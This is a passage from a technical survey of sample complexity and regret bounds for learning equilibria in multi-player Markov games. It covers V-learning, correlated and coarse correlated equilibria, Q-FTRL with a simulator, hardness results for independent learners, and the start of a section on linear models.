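Jin and colleagues use Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL), in a form that makes an action's probability fall exponentially with its estimated total loss. The estimate for the chosen action is its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. (A small constant added to the probability keeps the estimate from exploding.) On average this gives the right loss for every action, but it is noisy: the estimate for action $a$ has a mean square of up to $1/\theta(a)$. Weighted by the probability $\theta(a)$ of playing the action, that is at most 1 per action and $A$ in total. With learning rate $\eta$, the regret over $t$ equally weighted rounds is at most of order

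$$\frac{\log A}{\eta}+\eta At,$$

and the best $\eta$ makes this about $\sqrt{At}$, or $\sqrt{A/t}$ per round, up to logarithms. The recency weights act as if only about $t/H$ of the visits counted, which gives the bound $\sqrt{HA/t}$.

The opponents affect only a player's losses, and the guarantee holds for any losses, so it does not depend on how many opponents there are or how many actions they have. All players learn from the same episodes, and the player with the most actions learns most slowly, so the bound contains $\max_iA_i$.

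### Assembling a policy from past episodes

The players' final distributions need not form an equilibrium. The policy that V-learning outputs instead replays the training history:

1. Before the episode, the players draw a number $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$.
2. At step $h$ in state $s$, they look up all visits to $s$ at that step before episode $k$. They draw visit $i$ with probability $\alpha_t^i$, where $t$ is the number of these visits, and replace $k$ with the episode in which visit $i$ took place.
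3. Each player draws an action from the distribution it used at that state in episode $k$, and they move to the next step with the new $k$.

Suppose $k$ is 900,000 and the players had visited the current state 100 times before that episode. They will probably pick one of the last ten visits, say one from episode 880,000. At the next state they consider only visits before episode 880,000, so $k$ moves backward through training as the episode goes on.

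This order matches how the players computed their estimates. On visit $i$, a player valued the next state using $V_{h+1}$ at that time, which came from still earlier visits. Apart from the bonuses, the players were therefore estimating the value of the replayed policy.

The players must all draw the same visits, which they can do by sharing a random seed before the episode. The shared $k$ makes the policy correlated. It also makes the policy non-Markov, because the states reached so far carry information about $k$. A deviating player could use this information, so the proof lets that player learn the drawn visit after each step. This can only help the deviator, and $V_h(s)$ is still an upper bound on the value it can achieve.

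To replay the history, the players must store on the order of $HSK\sum_iA_i$ numbers, by Jin and colleagues' count. With 5 million episodes and five players with five actions each, that is 12.5 billion numbers, whereas a table with a probability for each joint action at every state and step has 312,500 entries. If the number of episodes and actions per player stay the same, the table is larger only with thirteen or more players.

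### Where the five powers of H come from

To bound the equilibrium gap, the proof adds a lower estimate for each player, which the algorithm itself never computes. Let $\delta_h^k$ be the largest difference between any player's upper and lower estimates at the state reached at step $h$ of episode $k$, and write $A$ for $\max_iA_i$. The bonuses must cover two errors:

- The bandit regret is $H\sqrt{HA/t}$, once the losses are scaled back up by $H$.
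- The random next states add noise of order $H\sqrt{H/t}$, which is smaller.

If the players have visited the state $t$ times before, in episodes $k_1,\dots,k_t$, then

$$\delta_h^k\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\,\delta_{h+1}^{k_i}+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{H^3A}{t}}\Big).$$

At each step, $K$ visits are spread over $S$ states, so the last term adds up to order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ over all episodes. There are $H$ steps, and errors grow by at most a factor of $e$ between them, so

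$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_1^k\ \lesssim\ H\sqrt{H^3SAK}=\sqrt{H^5SAK}.$$

The output policy starts from a random $k$, so its gap is at most the average of $\delta_1^k$, which is $\sqrt{H^5SA/K}$. Setting this equal to ε gives the sample complexity.

Two of the five powers of $H$ come from the range of the values, two from adding errors over $H$ steps, and one from the recency weights. The lower bound has three. Jin and colleagues suggest that one of the two extra powers could be removed if the bandit algorithm had a regret bound that depends on variances, much as Bernstein's inequality removes a factor of $\sqrt H$ from the regret of Nash-VI. Single-agent Q-learning with the same step size already achieves this reduction and needs order $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The other extra power comes from the recency weights. Feng and colleagues avoid it in two-player zero-sum games by variance reduction,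 but their bound grows with the number of joint actions.

This bound contains $S$, the number of states, whereas the bound for Multi-Nash-VI contains $S^2$. The values $V_{h+1}$ the player will use on a visit are already fixed when the environment draws the next state, so the noise can be bounded directly, without covering all possible value functions at once.

V-learning has the better bound whenever $S\prod_iA_i$ exceeds $H\max_iA_i$, which nearly always holds with many players. In two-player zero-sum games, the comparison is with Nash-VI, which needs order $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for small ε. V-learning then has the better bound only if both players have more than $H^2$ actions, which is 100 in the running example.

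### Correlated equilibria

To find a CE, the bandit algorithm needs low swap regret, which is the difference between its losses and those under the best fixed rule for replacing each action with another.

Jin and colleagues adapt a construction by Blum and Mansour. For each state and step, the player runs $A$ copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each action $b$. Copy $b$ proposes a distribution $\tilde\theta(\cdot\mid b)$ to play in place of $b$, and the player uses a distribution $\theta$ that these replacements leave unchanged:

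$$\theta(a)=\sum_b\theta(b)\,\tilde\theta(a\mid b).$$

Copy $b$ receives a share $\theta(b)$ of the loss, and its low regret ensures that the player could not have gained much by always playing some other action when told to play $b$.

The extra copies raise the regret. Each has its own term $\log A/\eta$, so together they contribute $A\log A/\eta$. The other term stays at about $\eta At$ because the shares add up to one. The best learning rate now gives a total of order $A\sqrt t$ instead of $\sqrt{At}$, and the number of episodes becomes

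$$\frac{H^5\,S\,\max_iA_i^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Song and colleagues' bound has $H^6$ instead of $H^5$, which they attribute to a slightly different algorithm for minimising swap regret. In the running example, the $H^5$ bound is 25 million episodes and the $H^6$ bound is 250 million. Multi-Nash-VI has the same bound for CE as for CCE, so V-learning has no advantage over it in this example with two players. With five players, V-learning needs about 125 times fewer episodes. The lower bound is linear in $\max_iA_i$ for both CE and CCE.

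More information about rewards has not reduced the power of $H$. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. Players observe the aggregate after each step, so they can work out the immediate reward of every action they could have taken. The paper's variant of V-learning, which updates values only at the end of each stage of visits, still needs $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a CCE and $H^5S\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a CE. The aggregate reveals only the immediate reward, which is at most 1. The value of the next state can be as large as $H-1$, and players still observe it only for the action they chose.

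### The price of a Markov policy

A Markov policy is easier to use than a replayed training history because players need to know only the current state and step. The obvious way to get one is to average the distributions the players used at each state.

For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues modify V-learning so that the estimates can only decrease, and prove that the averaged policies form an approximate NE with the same number of episodes. The proof relies on all equilibria of a zero-sum game having the same value. In a general-sum game, the value of the averaged policy at step $h+1$ may differ considerably from the estimates that the players used when learning step $h$, so what they learned at step $h$ may be wrong.

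One remedy is to finish learning step $h+1$ before starting on step $h$, so that the later values no longer change. But the states that players reach at step $h+1$ depend on what they do earlier, which they have not learned yet. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, gave the first algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns a Markov CCE without a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, give its sample complexity as

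$$\frac{H^{10}\,S^3\,\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^3},$$

which is 50 trillion episodes in the running example.

A factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$ arises if a learner must reach the same accuracy at every state that matters. It can ignore states that players reach with probability below about $\varepsilon/(H^2S)$, because together they change the expected reward by at most $\varepsilon$. A state just above this threshold comes up about once every $H^2S/\varepsilon$ episodes, and learning it to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits, so the number of episodes needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

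Such accuracy is unnecessary, because an error at a rarely reached state has little effect on the gap. If players reach a state with probability $p$, the error there after $K$ episodes is about $1/\sqrt{pK}$, but it contributes only $p$ times that, or $\sqrt{p/K}$, to the gap. On the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes can therefore be enough.

Wang and colleagues achieve this rate with policy replay, in an algorithm that also works with linear features in place of a table. To explore, the players start each episode with a policy drawn at random from all those learned so far, which takes them back to the states that earlier policies reached. They then learn a new policy from the last step backward, with fresh episodes for each step and fixed values for the steps after it. If they computed a new policy in every iteration, iteration $t$ would take order $t$ episodes, and the total would grow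 as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The accelerated version, AVLPR, revises the policy only a logarithmic number of times and needs

$$\frac{H^6\,S^2\,\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Cui and colleagues independently improved the tabular rate in the same way in 2023.

In the running example, AVLPR needs 500 million episodes, $HS=100$ times as many as V-learning. Like AVLPR, Multi-Nash-VI outputs a Markov policy, and it needs only 25 million episodes with two players. With five players, AVLPR has the better bound.

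Dropping the dependence on the step as well would make the problem much harder. Daskalakis and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the state, in games that continue indefinitely with discounted rewards. Finding such a policy that is an approximate CCE from every starting state is PPAD-hard, even when there are two players who take turns and the discount factor and accuracy are fixed. If the policy has to be an approximate CCE only for a given distribution of starting states, their hardness result depends on an unproved conjecture.

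### What a simulator adds

A learner with a generative model can sample any state, so it can learn the steps in reverse order. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, by Li, Chi and colleagues, uses this in an algorithm called Q-FTRL.

Q-FTRL runs $K$ rounds for each step, where $K$ now counts rounds instead of episodes. In each round, for every state and each of its own actions, each player draws the other players' actions from their current policies and samples one next state from the simulator. A round uses $S\sum_iA_i$ transitions, which is 100 for the two-player game and 250 for the five-player game. Trying every joint action once in every state would use 250 and 31,250.

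For each of its own actions, a player averages the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then shifts probability toward actions with high averages. The sampling is adaptive because the learner calls the simulator mostly for joint actions that the players currently favour. Joint actions that the players are unlikely to play have little effect on a player's average payoff, so the learner loses little by neglecting them.

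This procedure avoids both of V-learning's extra powers of $H$. The values at the next step are final, so old samples do not go out of date. The step size can then be of order $\log K/k$ in round $k$, and the recency weights contribute a logarithmic factor instead of a factor of $H$.

The other power goes because Li and colleagues prove a regret bound for FTRL that depends on variances. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of a player's reward plus next-state value when it draws its action from its current policy. Up to logarithms, the regret per round at a state is at most of order

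$$\frac{H+\sigma^2}{\sqrt{KH}}.$$

As before, the variances over an episode add up to about $H^2$ at most, and so do the $H$ copies of $H$. The total error is then of order

$$\frac{H^2+H^2}{\sqrt{KH}}=2\sqrt{\frac{H^3}{K}},$$

and $K=H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds per step are enough. With $H$ steps and $S\sum_iA_i$ transitions per round, Q-FTRL finds an ε-approximate CCE with order

$$\frac{H^4\,S\,\sum_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

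transitions, the equivalent of $H^3S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The bound holds for every ε up to $H$, so there is no initial phase. The output is a Markov policy, and its gap is at most ε from every starting state. In two-player zero-sum games, the players can use their marginal policies independently to get an approximate NE.

### The remaining gaps

The table compares the bounds for a target gap of $\varepsilon=1$, omitting constants and logarithms. For every method except SPoCMAR, dividing the bound by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the number of episodes for other targets.

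| | Finds | Episodes | 2 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI | Markov NE, CE or CCE | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million | 3.1 billion |
| V-learning | CCE | $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 million | 5 million |
| V-learning | CE | $H^5S\max_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 25 million | 25 million |
| SPoCMAR | Markov CCE | $H^{10}S^3\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^3$ | 50 trillion | 50 trillion |
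| AVLPR | Markov CCE | $H^6S^2\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 500 million | 500 million |
| Q-FTRL (simulator) | Markov CCE | $H^3S\sum_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Lower bound | | $H^3S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50,000 | 50,000 |

V-learning's upper bound for learning a CCE by playing episodes is $H^2$ times the lower bound, or 100 times in the running example. With a simulator, the upper and lower bounds differ only in that the upper has $\sum_iA_i$ where the lower has $\max_iA_i$, a factor of at most $m$. Chen and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

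The sum appears in the Q-FTRL bound because each player requests its own transitions. V-learning has the maximum because one episode informs all the players at once. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brings this sharing to the simulator for robust games, where players go by worst-case values. In each round, the players draw one joint action and all learn from the same batch of next states. The bound is

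$$\frac{H^5D^4\,S\,\max_iA_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

transitions, where $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$, and $\rho$ is the smallest distance from the true probabilities that any player allows for.

The fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from robustness. A worst-case value is not an average over next states, so a single next state cannot give an unbiased estimate of it. Wang therefore needs a batch in each round, and both the batch size and the number of rounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

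In an ordinary game, one next state per round gives an unbiased estimate, so the same scheme should work without batches. With $K$ rounds at each state and step, bandit regret gives an error of about $H\sqrt{\max_iA_i/K}$ per step and $H^2\sqrt{\max_iA_i/K}$ over an episode. Reducing the episode error to $\varepsilon$ takes about $K=H^4\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ rounds at each state and step, or $H^5S\max_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ transitions in total. In the running example, this is equivalent to 500,000 episodes for any number of players. This argument is only a sketch. Its bound is worse than Q-FTRL's for five players, but it would be better for more than ten players with five actions each.

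This sketch is still a factor of $H$ from the lower bound because it uses worst-case ranges instead of variances. Q-FTRL avoids this factor because a player sees a sample for each of its actions in every round. With shared samples, a player sees only the result of the action it chose, as in V-learning. A suitable variance-dependent regret bound for adversarial bandits could therefore close the gap in the simulator setting and remove one of V-learning's two extra powers of $H$.

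## Why does learning an equilibrium not guarantee low regret along the way?

V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium without counting joint actions, but its guarantee covers only a policy assembled after training. During training, the players can be far from equilibrium in every episode even if the average of everything they have played is an equilibrium. The matching-pennies cycle in the first section was a mild case of this. The contrast is sharper in a game that Shapley studied in 1964. Each player picks a letter, and each entry gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

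| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first player wants to match the second player's letter, and the second wants to choose the letter after the first player's, with A following C. Suppose both start with A, and after each episode the loser switches to the letter that would have won. Play then cycles through six of the nine cells: AA, AB, BB, BC, CC, CA and back to AA. Each player wins half the time. Any fixed letter would have won only a third of the time, so after every full cycle each player's external regret is $-K/6$, which is better than zero. But in every episode the loser could have earned 1 by choosing another letter, so the equilibrium regret is $K$.

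Now suppose the players roll a die before each episode to pick one of the six cells. The resulting distribution is a CCE, and even a CE. If the first player is told to play B, the second will play B or C with equal probability, so the first player would win no more often by switching to C. The frequencies are the same as in the cycle, but a deviating player no longer knows which cell comes next.

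The players cannot reproduce this average by randomising independently with the same frequencies, because a third of the time they would land on the three cells that pay nothing. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) points out that players may randomise independently in every round and still produce an average that is not a product distribution. This is why low external regret leads to a CCE and not to a Nash equilibrium.

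### What the V-learning proof bounds

The analysis of V-learning includes a bound that resembles a regret bound but applies to policies the players do not use while they learn. The differences $\delta_1^k$ between the players' upper and lower estimates add up to at most order $\sqrt{H^5S\max_iA_i\,K}$ over $K$ episodes. The version of the proof by Song and colleagues makes explicit that the estimates in episode $k$ bound the values of a "certified" policy, which replays visits from before episode $k$. The sum therefore bounds the gaps of the certified policies.

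The players could not use the certified policy in every episode, because each player's bandit algorithm needs data on how its latest distribution performs against the others' latest distributions. The gap of these latest policies has no bound. The players must therefore use some episodes for training, and their regret depends on how many.

### Exploring first, then committing

The simplest approach is to do all the training at the start and then play V-learning's output for the rest of the time, with a new shared random seed in every episode. The first section gave the regret of such a scheme as at most $HC/\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon K$, where $C/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of training episodes. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$,

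$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ \lesssim\ (HC)^{1/3}K^{2/3}.$$

For a CCE, Jin and colleagues have $C=H^5S\max_iA_i$, which gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)\ \lesssim\ H^2\Big(S\max_iA_i\Big)^{1/3}K^{2/3}.$$

If the players do not know $K$ in advance, they can restart each time the number of episodes doubles, which multiplies the bound by at most 2.7.

In the running example, the bound is $368K^{2/3}$ for any number of players. The Multi-Nash-VI bound is $5{,}000\sqrt K$ with two players and $55{,}900\sqrt K$ with five. The table divides each bound by $K$ to give the average gap per episode, again omitting constants and logarithms.

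| Episodes | V-learning, then commit | Multi-Nash-VI, 2 players | Multi-Nash-VI, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 3.7 | 5.0 | above the maximum of 10 |
| $10^8$ | 0.79 | 0.50 | 5.6 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| $10^{14}$ | 0.0079 | 0.0005 | 0.0056 |

The bounds cross at

$$K=\frac{S^4\big(\prod_iA_i\big)^3}{\big(\max_iA_i\big)^2}$$

episodes, which is about 6 million with two players and $10^{13}$ with five. The horizon cancels because both bounds are proportional to $H^2$. Multi-Nash-VI always has the better bound eventually, but with many players that may take longer than anyone could run the game.

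For a CE, V-learning's extra factor of $\max_iA_i$ raises the bound to $630K^{2/3}$. With two players, the crossing point falls to 250,000 episodes, which is also where the Multi-Nash-VI bound first drops below the trivial $HK$, so exploring first has no advantage.

A better exploration algorithm would reduce the factor multiplying $K^{2/3}$ but leave the exponent at ⅔. Even if $C$ matched the lower bound of $H^3S\max_iA_i$, the regret bound would be $79K^{2/3}$. Spreading the training out also leaves the exponent at ⅔. If the players train in a random fraction $p$ of the episodes, those episodes contribute at most $pHK$ regret, and each of the other episodes has a gap of about $\sqrt{C/(pK)}$. The best choice of $p$ again gives $(HC)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$.

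Multi-Nash-VI avoids this trade-off because it explores with the same policies it plays. The gap in an episode is at most the uncertainty about the joint actions the players are about to try, so an episode with a large gap yields useful data. But this argument requires a bonus for every joint action.

### Is there a √K bound without joint actions?

There appears to be no algorithm for general-sum Markov games whose equilibrium regret grows as $\sqrt K$ without a factor that grows with the number of joint actions. No known lower bound rules out such an algorithm for CE or CCE.

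The result that comes closest on paper is for robust games with linear features. Gai and Shi prove a regret bound that becomes

$$H^2S\Big(\max_iA_i\Big)^2\sqrt{T}$$

for a table. It contains no product of action numbers, but $T$ counts rounds, and each round contains many episodes. For every player, step and iteration of an inner loop, the algorithm collects a fresh batch of trajectories. The theorem sets both the batch size and the number of iterations to $T$, so one round uses about $mHT^2$ trajectories. The regret counts only the gap of the one policy distribution that the round produces.

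For a gap of 1 in the two-player example, the theorem requires about 625 million rounds, each using about $8\times10^{18}$ trajectories. This is a sample-complexity result stated as a regret bound. If the regret included the exploration trajectories, the theorem would not rule out linear growth.

Some special games avoid the product of the players' action counts. In a congestion game, players choose among shared facilities such as roads, and the reward from a facility depends only on how many players use it. With $m$ players and $F$ facilities, a learner has to estimate only $mF$ average rewards, even though the number of joint actions may be far larger. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (2022) studies Nash regret in these one-step games.

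These games also have a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Any strategy that maximises the potential is a Nash equilibrium, so the players in effect have a common objective. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) uses the potential to bound both the Nash regret and each player's own regret in congestion games by order $K^{4/5}$, with only a logarithmic dependence on the number of actions. The exponent is worse than ⅔, but the guarantee is for Nash equilibria, which are intractable to compute in general games with many players.

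### One player against arbitrary opponents

A more modest aim is for each player to keep its own external regret low. A standard bandit algorithm achieves this against any opponents in a one-step game, but doing so in Markov games can take exponentially many episodes.

The lower bound comes from work by Tian and colleagues. As Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*, state it, a learner's regret in the worst case is at least of order

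$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^HK},\ K\big\}.$$

The game is zero-sum, the learner does not know the transition probabilities, and the opponent may play a different Markov policy in each episode.

A game like a combination lock shows where the exponential comes from. The learner chooses between two actions at each of $H$ steps, and only one secret sequence of actions is correct. At each step the game is in one of two states, depending on whether the learner has followed the sequence so far. The opponent randomly swaps the names of these states through its own hidden actions, so the learner cannot tell whether it has made a mistake. At the end, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability ½, or with slightly higher probability if the whole sequence was correct.

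The best fixed policy always plays the secret sequence. The learner has to test the $2^H$ sequences one by one, which is a bandit problem with $N = 2^H$ arms and regret of order $\sqrt{NK}$. If the learner could see the opponent's actions, it could undo the renaming and find the sequence one step at a time.

With ten steps, the lower bound is about $32\sqrt K$, less than the single-agent bound of $224\sqrt K$. With 50 steps, regret grows linearly for the first $10^{15}$ episodes. In self-play, the learning procedure chooses every player's policy and sees every action, so it never faces the kind of opponent the lower bound assumes.

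### Players who randomise independently

Even if all players use the same algorithm and none tries to cause trouble, low regret may be out of reach. Foster and colleagues prove three results about sequences of product policies in which every player's regret is sublinear, meaning that the average per episode goes to zero:

- With two players and Markov policies, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce such a sequence unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.
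- With three players, the same holds even if the policies may depend on the history of the episode. The assumption is slightly stronger: randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in PPAD either.
- With $m$ players and an unknown game, any algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(m)}$ episodes, however much computing time it has.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm knows the game. All three apply to a central procedure that controls every player, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

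The proofs turn such a sequence into an approximate Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, which the players repeat at every step of an episode. If they used $K$ product policies, a deviating player can watch the opponents' moves and infer which one they are using. A standard way of combining $K$ predictors limits the total prediction error over the episode, measured in logarithmic loss, to $\ln K$. For a million policies this is about 14, so over an episode of 1,000 steps the predicted probabilities are off by at most about 8 percentage points on average. The player can therefore nearly best-respond at most steps. If this deviation gains little, the strategies at a typical step are close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game.

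This answers a question about V-learning. In 2022, Erez and colleagues still described the regret of the policies it plays while learning as unclear. V-learning runs in polynomial time and those policies are product Markov policies, so under the first assumption they cannot always have sublinear external regret. They cannot always have sublinear equilibrium regret either, because equilibrium regret is at least as large as external regret.

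This argument does not apply to the policy that V-learning outputs, because that policy draws a new past visit at every step. It can therefore be a mixture of as many as $K^H$ product policies instead of $K$. The bound on the total prediction error then rises from $\ln K$ to $H\ln K$, or $\ln K$ per step, which is too weak to help a deviating player.

Correlation within each episode also allows coordinated self-play to have low regret. The CCE version of Multi-Nash-VI draws the players' actions jointly, runs in time polynomial in the number of joint actions, and has $\sqrt K$ equilibrium regret. The NE version uses product policies and also has low regret, but it needs a subroutine that may take impractically long. The exponential bound for many players likewise applies only to product policies, so it leaves open whether correlated play could achieve $\sqrt K$ regret that doesn't depend on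 the number of joint actions.

### What independent players can achieve

Weaker goals can be achieved. Erez and colleagues gave the first positive result, a bound on every player's swap regret when all players run their algorithm. In the basic setting, called full information, each player learns after every episode the exact expected return of each of its actions in every state, given the policies the other players just used.

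For each player, the environment changes whenever the other players change their policies. The player's regret is a sum over states, weighted by how often the alternative policy would have reached each one, and these weights drift in a way the player cannot observe. Erez and colleagues therefore use an algorithm whose policies change slowly, so that the weights stay nearly constant. To control the drift, they also give every action a minimum probability $\gamma$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt K/\gamma+\gamma K$, and the best choice, $\gamma=K^{-1/4}$, gives $K^{3/4}$.

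The full bound, with $S$ counted per step, is

$$m\,H^{7/2}\sqrt S\,\Big(\max_iA_i\Big)^2K^{3/4}.$$

In the two-player example this bound is $500{,}000K^{3/4}$, which falls below the trivial bound $HK$ only after about $6\times10^{18}$ episodes. If the players have to estimate returns from their own episodes, the exponent of $K$ rises to $8/9$, and the proof assumes they reach every state with at least some fixed probability whatever policies they play.

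This does not contradict the hardness results, because the deviations here depend only on the current state and the action the player would have taken. A player who remembers earlier moves in the episode might still gain a lot.

Other full-information work bounds how quickly an output policy approaches equilibrium, but not the regret of the policies played along the way. In 2022, Erez and colleagues cited a rate of $K^{-3/4}$ for general-sum games. Two papers from 2024 improved this to $1/K$ up to logarithmic factors. Cai and colleagues did so for CE, and *$\widetilde{O}(T^{-1})$ Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* did so for both CE and CCE. Yorulmaz and Başar sharpened the rate for CCE to $\log K/K$ in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025). Their proof bounds a weighted regret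 at each state, with recency weights like those in V-learning.

Full information removes all sampling noise, so the $1/K$ gap measures how many rounds of computation the players need. Comparing it with the usual, much larger $1/\sqrt K$ is therefore misleading. If the players had to estimate returns from actual episodes, they would again need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$.

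In September 2026, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, bounded the regret of the played policies against deviations that use memory. With full information and no coordination of any kind, each player's average regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$K^{-3/(3H+1)}.$$

The players learn slowly at early steps of the episode and faster at later ones, because the unobserved weights at a step depend only on how policies change at earlier steps. The drawback is an exponent that shrinks as the horizon grows. For ten steps it is $3/31$. With the theorem's constants, reaching an average regret of 1 in the two-player example would take more than $10^{48}$ episodes.

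The result is more useful for discounted games, where a discount factor $\gamma<1$ reduces the weight of each later step. Only the early steps matter much. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a target of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the players can ignore everything after step 51. The number of relevant steps grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the number of episodes grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$, up to factors for the other features of the game. This rate is quasi-polynomial, slightly faster than any polynomial. If the players see only their own trajectories, Yorulmaz and colleagues again need to assume that every state is reachable.

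They also show that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. If the standard PPAD-complete problem takes exponential time, then for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach every accuracy that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. This result also concerns mixtures of polynomially many product policies.

### Regret against the value of the game

Nash-value regret also allows for arbitrary opponents, but uses a weaker benchmark. It compares the learner's reward with the value of the game, which is the most the learner could guarantee itself against a worst-case opponent. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian et al., 2020) gives a variant of V-learning that keeps this regret to order $K^{2/3}$, regardless of how many actions the opponent has. The paper leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

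Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, the November 2026 paper mentioned in the section on zero-sum games, reached $\sqrt K$. Their result holds for a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value, which assumes that the opponent can choose only among the strategies it actually used. Write $\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)$ for the opponent's strategy at state $s$ and step $h$ of episode $k$. In terms of rewards, the benchmark is

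$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)=\max_x\ \min_{k\le K}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim x,\ b\sim\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r_h(s,a,b)+P_hV_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s,a,b)\big],$$

where $x$ is the learner's distribution over its own actions. If the opponent never changes its policy, this is the value of a best response, and the regret is ordinary external regret. The more strategies the opponent uses, the closer the benchmark may come to the value of the game.

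It is hard for V-learning to reach $\sqrt K$ here because its estimates lag behind the opponent. Suppose that, over a million episodes, the loss at a second-step state is 0 in the first 990,000 and 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average at that state never rises above 0.01. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the learner's first-step algorithm therefore receives a total loss of at most 100, while the actual loss is 10,000. Forgetting old data faster would reduce the lag but make the estimates noisier. If the algorithm restarts every $W$ episodes, the lag adds roughly $W$ to the regret and the noise adds roughly $K/\sqrt W$, and balancing them gives $K^{2/3}$. Liu, Luo and colleagues prove that one such restarting version of V-learning cannot do better in the worst case.

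Their algorithm keeps a large set of candidate tables of predicted future loss from every state. It learns across episodes how much weight to give each table, and mixes the tables' recommended actions differently at each state so that the predictions stay consistent with the loss of the policy it plays. The regret bound is $H^{3/2}S_{\mathrm{all}}\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ is the learner's number of actions and $S_{\mathrm{all}}=HS$ is the number of states over all steps. This equals the earlier $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, or $7{,}071\sqrt K$ in the running example. The single-agent lower bound is smaller by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, about 32 in the example.

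The algorithm is impractical because the number of candidate tables is exponential in the number of states. For a million episodes of the running example, it would have to store about $10^{596}$ tables. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

In a general-sum game, the value a player can guarantee itself may also be well below what it earns in an equilibrium. In the coordination game from the first section, the first player can guarantee only ⅓, but earns ¾ on average in the mediator's coin-flip equilibrium.

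## How much does a linear model lose against a table?

All the bounds so far are for learners that estimate every table entry separately. Real games often have far too many states for that, so much of the theory assumes a known structure that links the entries. The simplest such structure is linear. The learner knows $d$ features of each state and joint action, and its regret bound depends on $d$ instead of the numbers of states and actions.

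A table is a special case of a linear model, so every regret bound for linear games also holds for tables, but it is usually loose there. In the two-player running example, the standard linear bound for zero-sum games is 790 times the leading term of the Nash-VI bound.

### Two linear models

In a linear game, each state and joint action has a known feature vector $\phi(s,\mathbf a)$ of $d$ numbers. Rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features:

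$$r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf a)=\langle\phi(s,\mathbf a),\theta_{i,h}\rangle,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)=\langle\phi(s,\mathbf a),\mu_h(s')\rangle.$$

The learner does not know $\mu_h$ and may not know $\theta_{i,h}$. When $\phi(s,\mathbf a)$ is a probability vector, we can think of the joint action as triggering one of $d$ kinds of event with those probabilities. The kind of event then determines the distribution of the next state.

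Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, studied this model for two players. Its main attraction is that for any function $V$ of the next state,

$$r_{i,h}+P_hV=\Big\langle\phi,\ \theta_{i,h}+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\Big\rangle.$$

The value of every policy is therefore linear in the features, and a learner working backward through the episode has to fit only $d$ coefficients per step. Assuming only that the values are linear would be weaker, but Xie and colleagues think that efficient algorithms probably need the stronger assumption.

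In a linear mixture game, the features also depend on the next state, and the unknown part is a set of $d$ weights per step:

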